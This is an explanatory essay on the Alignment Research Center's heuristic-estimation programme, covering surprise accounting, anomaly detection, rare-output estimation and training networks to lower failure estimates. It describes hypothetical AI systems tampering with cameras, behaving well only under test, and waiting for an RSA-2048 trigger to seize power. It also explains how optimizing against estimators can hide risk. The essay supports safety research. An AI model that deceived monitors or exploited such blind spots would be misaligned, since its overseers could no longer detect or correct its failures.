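The estimator would have to use this note without verifying it. ARC does not require verification, partly because it could multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, or about a trillion for a network with a trillion parameters. Instead, ARC asks that the estimates be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. The arguments in earlier sections were misleading even though every step was valid. An unverified explanation could also contain false statements, so the approach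 depends heavily on the loss.

### Charging an explanation for its length

ARC's main proposal for the loss is surprise accounting, which measures everything in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has one bit and ten heads in a row have ten. The loss is a sum of two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

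The first part counts the free choices in the explanation. Each choice between two equally likely options costs one bit.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight inputs and always outputs 1. Its two halves read the same inputs and feed a final gate. There are 256 possible inputs, so if each output were a coin toss, a constant output of 1 would have a surprise of 256 bits. The table shows how the total falls as the explanation grows:

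| What the explanation includes | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs 1 for three quarters of random inputs, which removes most of the surprise for one bit. The NOT gates follow a pattern that makes the two halves tend to disagree, raising the chance of a 1 to about 78%. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together with the NOT gates, this makes the halves exact opposites, so one of them always outputs 1.

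Including the pattern of NOT gates in the explanation adds 15 bits to the total surprise and removes only 15.1. A search that took a step only when it brought a clear immediate gain might stop before reaching the complete explanation. ARC suggests detecting this by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other as its opposite, so there was no more structure to find once the total reached 23 bits, and a search that stopped at 107 bits would have missed some. But nobody has a comparable count of how much selection went into a large trained network.

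The number of bits an explanation needs also depends on what else the network might have been. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but four if the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates. There is no standard list of alternatives for the parts of a trained network, so a developer who could choose the list could reduce the number of bits a favoured explanation needs.

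### How much selection the free bits allow

An explanation with n free bits gives an optimizer a choice among 2ⁿ arguments. Suppose that each argument leads to an estimate with an independent, normally distributed (Gaussian) error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the optimizer picks the highest estimate. On average, this overstates the true value by at most

√(2 ln 2ⁿ) = √(2n ln 2) standard deviations.

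| Free bits | Largest average overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 118 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 million |

With 20 bits, the optimizer has about a million arguments to choose from, and the error of the one it selects actually averages about 4.9 standard deviations. The limit still holds if the errors are related, since arguments with similar errors give the optimizer less to choose from. It also holds for the earlier sum of 10,000 terms, where deciding whether to show each term takes one bit. The limit there is 118 standard deviations, and showing only the positive terms moved the estimate by 50.

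Surprise accounting adds about as many bits for an argument as selection can gain by luck. An error of z standard deviations is a coincidence of roughly z²/(2 ln 2) bits, which equals n when z = √(2n ln 2). If researchers fix in advance how many bits each explanation adds, and the behaviour is random, the probability that at least one explanation lowers the total by k bits or more is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. The best explanation of the circuit lowers the total by 233 bits, so luck is not a plausible reason for its success.

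The calculation covers only errors that vary from one argument to the next. If all 2ⁿ arguments omit a relevant fact, they share an error that the standard deviation doesn't reflect. For example, every simple estimate for Fermat's equation with cubes leaves out Viète's identity. With a trillion free bits, the limit is too loose to be useful even without shared errors. The length penalty can make the optimizer prefer shorter explanations, but it doesn't correct the chosen explanation's estimate.

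### A familiar result with an unfamiliar cause

One proposed use for a fitted explanation is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would look for inputs on which a network performs well for unusual reasons. In the introduction to an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) presents it as a possible warning of treacherous turns, in which a system that had behaved well begins to act against its operators. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The cameras could show the diamond because it is still there or because someone has tampered with them.

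The Alignment Research Center describes the test in terms of the network's loss, which is low when the network appears to do well:

1. Find an explanation from which the estimator derives the network's low average loss in training. Without any explanation, the estimator would treat the network as random and predict a high loss.
2. Take a new input on which the loss is also low, and have the estimator predict that loss from the same explanation.
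3. Flag the input if the prediction is high, because the explanation then doesn't account for the network's success.

Suppose a network guards the vault, and its loss is 0 if the cameras show the diamond and 1 if they don't. Without an explanation, the estimator predicts a loss of 0.5. The fitted explanation traces how the network keeps the door locked, which lowers the prediction to 0.01. One night the network leaves the door open and plays an old recording to the cameras. The loss is still 0, but the explanation doesn't cover recordings, so the estimator predicts 0.5 and flags the input.

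If the explanation also includes the true statement that the network can play old recordings, the estimator can predict the low loss on that night, and it raises no flag. The error with the hand-picked sums came from leaving out correct computations, but here adding a true statement hides the difference between a guarded diamond and a stolen one. A person who wanted few flags, or an optimizer that favoured explanations with few flags, could keep adding true descriptions of what the network can do.

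Surprise accounting discourages such additions if the network never played recordings in training, because they add bits to the explanation and save none. But suppose describing the trick takes 300 bits, and leaving it out adds one bit of surprise for each training input on which the network used it. The explanation with the fewest total bits then leaves the trick out if the network used it 100 times, but includes it if the network used it 1,000 times. In the second case, the detector will treat the cheating as normal and ignore it from then on.

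Penalizing length could also favour vague explanations. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, points out that people often explain events by someone's goals. For example, they expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job. Someone could likewise explain the vault by saying that a capable system is trying to make the cameras show a diamond. This is short and may be true, but it fits equally well whether the system locks the door or fakes the image. Matolcsi doubts that explanations can avoid appealing to goals in a world full of agents, and doesn't know how many such appeals an estimator could safely accept.

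The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up anomaly detection partly because it is otherwise unclear when an explanation is good enough (Matolcsi, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, 2025). ARC once expected to make significant progress within six months on checking whether a behaviour happens "because of" an explanation. But as of 2026, according to ARC, nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC had mostly set the work aside.

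Researchers have built anomaly detectors that don't need a heuristic estimator. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested several in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some distinguished normal from anomalous behaviour well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested. The researchers think the techniques may be useful when little is at stake.

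### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

The choice of loss would matter less if an estimator could detect misleading explanations. ARC has looked for a general rule for doing this, based on how a rational person revises beliefs. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. The principle of unpredictable errors applies this idea to heuristic estimators: an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors.

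The Alignment Research Center first tried to formalize the principle by asking an estimator about its own estimates. It calls one version iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments, let Π′ be a part of that set, and write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given Π. Then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In ARC's sum of twenty digits, the first computation moves the estimate to 90.5. If the estimator then has to predict what its estimate will be after the second computation, it should also answer 90.5. The second computation lowers the estimate to 90, but the first gives no reason to expect that.

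A second version, error orthogonality, concerns two quantities. If an estimator could predict that its high estimates of one quantity would come with overestimates of the other, it should already have lowered the second estimate.

ARC found both versions hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing questions about its own output and returning the required answer, without reasoning any better about anything else. The rules also don't determine what an estimator should return for simple quantities, since even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

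ARC therefore tried a third version, called accuracy, which uses the actual average of the errors over a known distribution of quantities. For a chosen predictor X, it requires that

the average of (Y − the estimate of Y) × X is zero.

With X = 1, this means the errors average to zero. With other choices of X, it means that adding any multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, meets this requirement.

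One of ARC's two reasons for rejecting accuracy was the amount of computation it requires. ARC proved that, for the average product of many related, normally distributed variables, finding the exact regression weights for easily computed partial sums can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

The other reason is that accuracy can require unreasonable estimates. ARC's example is the permanent of a table of numbers, which for a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Three quick estimates use the totals of the rows, of the columns and of the whole table:

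- Rows: (a + b)(c + d)/2
- Columns: (a + c)(b + d)/2
- Whole table: (a + b + c + d)²/8

If the entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best weighted sum is 0.8 times the first two estimates minus 0.4 times the third. For a table that contains a 10 and three zeros, this gives −5. But the permanent of a table without negative entries can't be negative, and here it is 0. Multiplying the first two estimates and dividing by the third gives the correct answer. ARC considers that formula natural for such tables, but it doesn't satisfy accuracy over any natural distribution.

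None of these versions protects against selected arguments. Suppose someone lists 5,000 positions in the sum of 10,000 terms before anyone knows the terms. An estimator that adds up the terms at those positions meets the accuracy requirement, since its errors average zero and are typically about 0.71. If someone instead looks at the terms and lists the positive ones, the same estimator is too high by about 50. The accuracy requirement doesn't cover this case because it averages over many sums while keeping the list of arguments fixed. Iterated estimation also allows this error. Before seeing the terms, the estimator predicts that its estimate will average zero after any given 5,000 computations, but that prediction is no longer reasonable if someone chose the computations for their values.

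A requirement could account for selection by also averaging over how arguments are chosen. ARC's current goal, the matching sampling principle, is to produce estimates at least as accurate as random sampling. Its "train and explain" version requires the estimates to be good on average when the same random choices produce both the network and its explanation. An explaining algorithm that consistently left out bad news would fail if the omissions made the estimates inaccurate enough.

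### Combining proof and statistics

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, doubted that a single formal language could combine statistical assumptions with logical proof. Arguments like the one about twin primes use both, but he thought this was a coincidence. Chemistry and information theory both apply to DNA, but that doesn't mean a theory unites them.

He later withdrew this objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To see why, suppose a circuit with 100 inputs always outputs 0. A random function of 100 inputs would do this with probability 1 in 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is effectively never. But if the wiring shows that the output depends on only three of the inputs, there are only eight cases, and a random function would give 0 in all of them with probability 1 in 256, so the behaviour is much less surprising. Another circuit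 might always output 0 because it tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis and would output 1 only if it found a counterexample. Explaining that circuit requires a proof. A language for explaining both circuits would need statistics and logic.

Vaintrob defends the programme but expects any fully general version to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour from anyone without the key. He also thinks heuristic arguments are unlikely to help much against deception that relies on cryptography, and would rather see the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study particular kinds of system. ARC intends to avoid the cryptographic problem by watching the network train, but says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

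### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi seriously doubts that anyone can create such a language, but he finds it even more daunting to decide what an explanation may leave unexplained. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows the word "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the history of the United States, which is not in the network, so an explanation has to accept the pairing as an empirical regularity, a fact about the training data that it does not explain further. ARC recommends Matolcsi's objections to readers who want to examine its plans.

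If an explanation may contain unexplained facts, an optimizer could use them in place of parts that are difficult to explain. For example, it could record as a regularity that the network behaves well whenever someone asks it to. That may be true in every test, but the explanation would not show whether the network behaves well because it is being tested. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to exclude facts like this one while allowing legitimate unexplained facts.

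His other main objection concerns capacity allocation, or how the search divides its effort. While he was at ARC, the plan was to give the search a budget equal to some percentage of the computing power used for training. Suppose a network encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, so the loss might reward the search for rediscovering Newton's theory. The search could use up its budget on such discoveries before it found the parts of the network that matter for deception, which may contribute nothing to the network's performance.

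Matolcsi also worried about companies that keep adapting an old model. ARC would have missed the original training and might have to ask the company to start from scratch. He put the full plan's probability of success at about zero and reported that his colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20%.

### One explanation for the whole network

A 2026 reply in the same thread describes a different plan. Paul Christiano almost certainly wrote it, since the writer mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano announced his return as its executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

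Under the new plan, an explanation may no longer assume facts about the network's own computation without explaining them. In 2025, ARC would have allowed an explanation to assume that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now wants the estimator to derive how much losing a queen lowers a particular network's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than someone could by playing a set of games. An explanation may still assume regularities, but only in the data, such as the pairing of "Barack" with "Obama". Christiano argues that a preference for simple facts will exclude the dangerous ones, because the claim that a network always behaves well, treated as an assumption about the data, is about as complicated as the network itself.

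The plan also removes the need to decide which behaviours to explain first. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of about the same size, learned during training to capture all of the network's structure. The estimator would compute the remaining details and become more accurate with more computing time. Christiano concedes that researchers would still have to decide which facts about the data to model, and proposes learning roughly the facts the network has learned.

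This greatly reduces the room for selection. If an optimizer could choose a trillion bits of explanation to support one particular answer, the earlier limit would allow an overstatement of more than a million standard deviations. The explanation could even contain the desired answer. ARC rules this out by requiring one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions, so the optimizer can't tailor it in advance to the answer that will matter.

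Some selection is still possible, because Christiano expects that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may need another n bits of advice. Someone who chose 20 bits of advice based on the resulting answer could still raise an estimate by up to about 5.3 standard deviations. A developer could also fit the explanation 1,000 times with different random choices and keep the most reassuring result, which could shift the estimate by up to about 3.7 standard deviations. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many times the developer had tried, as they can with the best of ten test results.

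The search would still favour whatever the loss rewards, just as the model in the access-policy experiment learned to pad its explanations. A loss that gave too little weight to part of a network's structure could distort every answer that depended on that part.

A requirement on average accuracy is weakest for unusual questions. If a question has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, its squared error is given a weight of only one millionth in the average, so its error can be up to 1,000 times the typical size the requirement allows. Questions about rare and dangerous behaviour could easily be of this kind, and ARC promises accuracy only for questions that are "not adversarially selected".

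The wording of a question can also matter. Christiano expects that a good explanation would let an estimator recognize an attempted takeover, because the estimator would sharply raise its estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong. But that estimate might not rise if the network could also deceive the investigators. To cover that case, the question has to be about what causes the observations, which is the problem anomaly detection was meant to solve.

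Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and Christiano thinks the chance of that is below 50%. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, so nobody has been able to measure how often an optimizer would choose a misleading explanation.

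## Training a network to lower an estimate of its own failures

A developer who can estimate how often a network will fail can also train the network to bring that estimate down. The optimizer then changes the network itself, as in the earlier search for a circuit that rarely outputs 1. This is how the Alignment Research Center ultimately hopes to use its estimators, in four steps:

1. Monitor training and record each piece of structure as the network acquires it.
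2. Turn the record into an explanation that the estimator can use.
3. Estimate the probability that the network will cause a catastrophe on a given range of inputs.
4. Adjust the network to lower the estimate, until it is acceptably small.

A separate program, the detector, would determine which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC suggests building it from AI models that investigate each output for signs of trouble. A second optimizer would search for the input ranges with the highest estimated risk.

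Ordinary training can do little about very rare failures because it learns from examples. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a training run with 100 million inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, so nothing in the run would discourage the behaviour. An estimate of the failure rate derived from the network's weights could be above zero even if nobody had seen a failure, and gradient descent could then lower that estimate.

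### How the estimate can fall while the risk rises

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. In ARC's example, each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸. Measuring this probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs of the network, but estimating the three frequencies and multiplying them would take about three million.

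The multiplication is correct for that network. It may not stay correct once training uses the result as its target, as a comparison of two hypothetical networks shows:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| How often each condition holds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Relation between the conditions | Independent | Always hold together |
| Estimated risk | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| True risk | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |

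Training that moved from A to B would lower the estimate a millionfold while making a catastrophe 10,000 times more likely. The estimator has all three frequencies right for both networks, but it lacks an argument that the conditions in B share a cause.

Training to lower the estimate favours the networks whose risk it understates most. Among networks with a true risk of one in a million, those with equally common, independent conditions get an estimate of one in a million, while those whose conditions always coincide get an estimate of 1 in 10¹⁸.

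An argument about the shared cause would raise B's estimate to 1 in 100,000, and training would move away from B. But it might then move towards a network whose conditions are related in another way that the explanation doesn't yet cover, so the explanation has to change with the network throughout training.

Training can also produce a network that causes harm the detector does not recognize. Even a perfect estimator will then give a low risk estimate, because it predicts only the detector's output. ARC proposed anomaly detection as a remedy but has mostly set it aside.

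### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's first experiments on this problem, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words. The task was to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token as the next one. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true frequencies, then selected up to 256 tokens per kind with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

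The method closest to ARC's ideas was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It records the model's internal activity just before the model chooses a token, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then presumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

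Two competing methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, then correct for how strongly the search favoured those inputs. One adjusts each input position separately, and the other accounts for interactions between positions.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 on this scale, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The average scores were as follows, with lower being better:

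| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, interacting positions | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling. QLD beat it but lost to both forms of importance sampling at every size. With many more runs, QLD improved but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, so its main limit was the presumption of independence, not a shortage of data.

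Wu and Hilton nevertheless saw a reason to continue with methods like QLD, because importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the behaviour. If a model misbehaved only when the SHA-256 output for its input matched one particular value, no feasible search would find such an input, but anyone could estimate the probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find failures and train on them, whereas QLD doesn't need to find a failure first.

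The ranking also depends on the scoring. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known frequencies, partly because their formula is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that developers would not have those frequencies in practice. They repeated the comparison with unadjusted estimates and a score that stays finite at zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found nothing and returned zero, while QLD's estimates were too high.

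They also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of simulated activity patterns, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so keeping one pattern in ten at each of nine stages would give an estimate of one in a billion. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it erred on the high side.

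QLD therefore seems the cautious choice for auditing a finished model, but Parulekar and Liu measured its bias on models that nobody had trained to lower QLD's estimates. Training a model to lower them could make the two parts coincide in exactly the cases that matter, and QLD's estimate would then be too low.

### Matching random sampling

The matching sampling principle spells out what it would take for an estimator to do as well as random sampling. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has a suitable estimator, and that every network of that architecture has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, with which the estimator meets three conditions:

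- Its running time is at most proportional to the time needed to run the network on N random inputs.
- Its squared error is no larger than that of the average of N random outputs. This must hold on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it works from the network's structure and follows ARC's rule against extrapolating from examined behaviour.

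The third condition has no formal definition yet. ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on about 49% of inputs. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%, and it takes about 10,000 random runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, an explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations of those bits to get the exact answer.

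If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 combinations and counts each of the others as one half. When the outputs follow no further pattern, its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs. This gain is modest because there is little structure to exploit. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Carrying statistics from layer to layer

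ARC's method for wide random networks carries summary statistics forward layer by layer. It is a form of cumulant propagation, a technique from the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Cumulants describe a distribution in increasing detail as their order rises. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

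A tiny network shows what each order contributes. Its input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output unit adds their signals, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. The task is to estimate the average output:

| What the estimator tracks | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.153 |
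| Third-order cumulants as well | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

Each hidden unit has a mean of about 0.40, so the sum minus 1 has a mean of −0.20, which ReLU turns into 0. Including the variances allows for the times when the sum exceeds 1, but the estimator still treats the hidden units as independent. In fact one is always zero when the other is active, so their covariance is negative and large sums are less common. The third-order cumulants then correct for the sum's lopsided distribution.

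An estimator that predicts an average well can still be very wrong about the probability of a rare event. Suppose the output unit instead indicates whether the sum of the two signals exceeds 4, which happens for about one input in 16,000. An estimator that tracks means, variances and the covariance, and treats the sum as normally distributed, puts the probability at about one in 18 million. The same statistics gave the average output to within 0.014, but this estimate is more than 1,000 times too low.

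The method works better on wide random networks. Each unit adds up many weakly related signals, so its distribution is close to normal and low-order cumulants describe most of it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests networks with 256 units per layer. For the same amount of computation, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

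Another experiment tested the method on rare events by having the last layer report whether a signal exceeded 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30% of the true value, whereas sampling was less accurate than guessing zero. The method remained more accurate than every alternative tested down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

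### Random networks and chosen networks

These results describe accuracy averaged over networks with random weights. Mild selection would do little harm to such an estimator. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 random networks whose failure probabilities centre on one in a million and typically vary by a factor of ten, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. If the failure probabilities and the estimation errors are both log-normally distributed, the lowest estimate will be about one in four billion, and that network's true failure probability will be about one in 800 million. The estimate is five times too low, but the network is still far safer than a typical one.

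Gradient descent is a much stronger search. It makes many small adjustments, each meant to lower the estimate, and can reach networks that random sampling would practically never find. The average error over random networks gives these networks almost no weight, so we can't infer from it how large the errors on them might be.

In one simple setting, ARC used gradient descent on an estimated loss to train a network eight units wide to imitate a random network sixteen units wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that this may be because the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the trained network stopped being random as it learned. The task involved no rare failures, so the experiment didn't test whether training would hide them.

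ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final weights. Cumulant propagation can fail even for these networks, because the final weights may make higher-order cumulants matter more than the low-order ones the method keeps. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress with a different approach, which gives the estimator tables of coefficients that describe what the network computes. ARC believes an algorithm can learn these coefficients during training. But the estimator must then sum an infinite series, and ARC could do this by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

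In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of the average activity in random networks. The contest's host, AIcrowd, says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard", and that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper.

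*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), a contest entry, describes a task with a network of 32 layers of 256 units and a computing budget large enough to run it roughly 65,000 times. The score multiplied the squared error by the share of the budget used. Cubature approximates an average by a weighted sum of values at chosen points, so it still relies on the network's outputs for particular inputs. An entry like this can score well without the reasoning from structure that ARC hopes to develop.

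### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

ARC assumes that when an estimator is badly wrong about a network, some argument would correct it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle of this kind, the no-coincidence principle, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

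A coincidence is outrageous only if it is too unlikely for the number of places someone could have looked. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of possibilities that take ten bits to specify. There are 1,024 of these, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* offered a precise version in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, where the output always determines the input. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

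For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. There would be about 1,024 such cases on average, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has no such cases, for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

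ARC conjectures that a fast checker exists for explanations of this property, with two features:

- For every circuit that has the property, some reasonably short explanation convinces the checker.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation convinces it.

The second feature would protect strongly against an optimizer that searches over explanations, but much less against one that can also choose the circuit. For 99% of random circuits, an optimizer could try every possible explanation without finding one that misled the checker. But the checker may accept misleading explanations for the remaining 1%, and an optimizer that could choose the circuit could pick one of those. Requiring the checker to reject misleading explanations for every circuit would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false.

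The evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC relies mainly on the intuition that something so unlikely must have a cause. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure responsible for the property was obvious on inspection, but small circuits have little room for obscure structure. Dunbar and Scott Aaronson have proposed, but not proved, a version for random neural networks with nearly independent outputs, in which the surprising property is that none of a given set of inputs produces an all-negative output. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and developers should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says it might then change its research direction.

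### Explanations that exist but that nobody can find

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, finding it may be infeasible. For example, someone could take the circuit that flips every bit, pick a few neighbouring gates at random, and replace them with different gates that have the same combined effect. After many thousands of these replacements, the circuit would still flip every bit, but its gates might look random. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether random local changes like these could hide the workings of any circuit.

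The final circuit still has an explanation, because the list of replacements leads back to the original circuit and a checker can verify each replacement in turn. Whoever made the replacements can provide this list, but someone who has only the final circuit may have no practical way to reconstruct the list.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its record of training to serve as that list and to contain whatever the network learns. In ARC's example, a network learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If a harmful plan depended on this fact, the estimator would have the fact too, even if no person did. ARC hopes that building the explanation will take about as much computation as training, and considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

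A complete record of training is not enough by itself. The weights of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, follow from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. This description is very short, but using it means running the whole training process again. ARC speculates that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. It calls its thinking on this part of the plan half-baked, and says that continued failure to work out even one non-trivial example "will be a huge red flag".

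Recording the training also has to work when the network is trained to lower the estimate. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle covers networks selected by training, because under it every training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm. But if a developer trains a network to lower the estimates based on one explaining algorithm, that creates a new training algorithm, and the explaining algorithm that suits it may be a different one. This second explaining algorithm could reveal that the network had exploited the first. Training against the second would create yet another training algorithm, and the principle doesn't guarantee that this process ever settles.

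### Failures too rare to train away

Matching the accuracy of sampling doesn't help much when failures are very rare. If a failure has probability p, the typical error from N random runs is about √(p/N). For a probability of one in a billion and a million runs, this is about 3 in 100 million, or 30 times the probability. An estimator that always returned zero would have a smaller error, so it would meet the accuracy requirement but provide no signal for training. ARC needs estimators that are far more accurate than the principle requires.

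Matolcsi doubts that good estimates of this kind are possible for realistic behaviour. Suppose an AI system fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in one prompt in 125 billion. But if untrue prompts tend to be unkind, all three may occur together far more often. This correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so an explanation of the network may not include it.

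ARC replies that the estimator only has to know as much as the network does. If the network has learned that untrue prompts tend to be unkind, the explanation should include this. Matolcsi considers the reply reasonable but thinks it gives up on predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur, since a network usually doesn't know what will trigger its own mistakes. He also spent a year at ARC and could not work out what "as much as the network knows" means.

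He takes another objection from an example by Paul Christiano. An AI system might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then try to seize power. Developers can't put the factors into a test because they don't know them. If they test random numbers of the right length instead, the chance of hitting a factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimator would then give a risk too small to stand out from the errors and other signals in training, so training wouldn't remove the behavior.

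ARC accepts that its method has to handle this case. It proposes letting developers define ranges of inputs they can't sample from, such as "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048". The system would fail nearly every time on that range, so the risk would no longer be too small to matter. But someone, or some optimizer, would have to think of that range, and the estimator would have to predict what the system does with a prompt that nobody can write. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing this.
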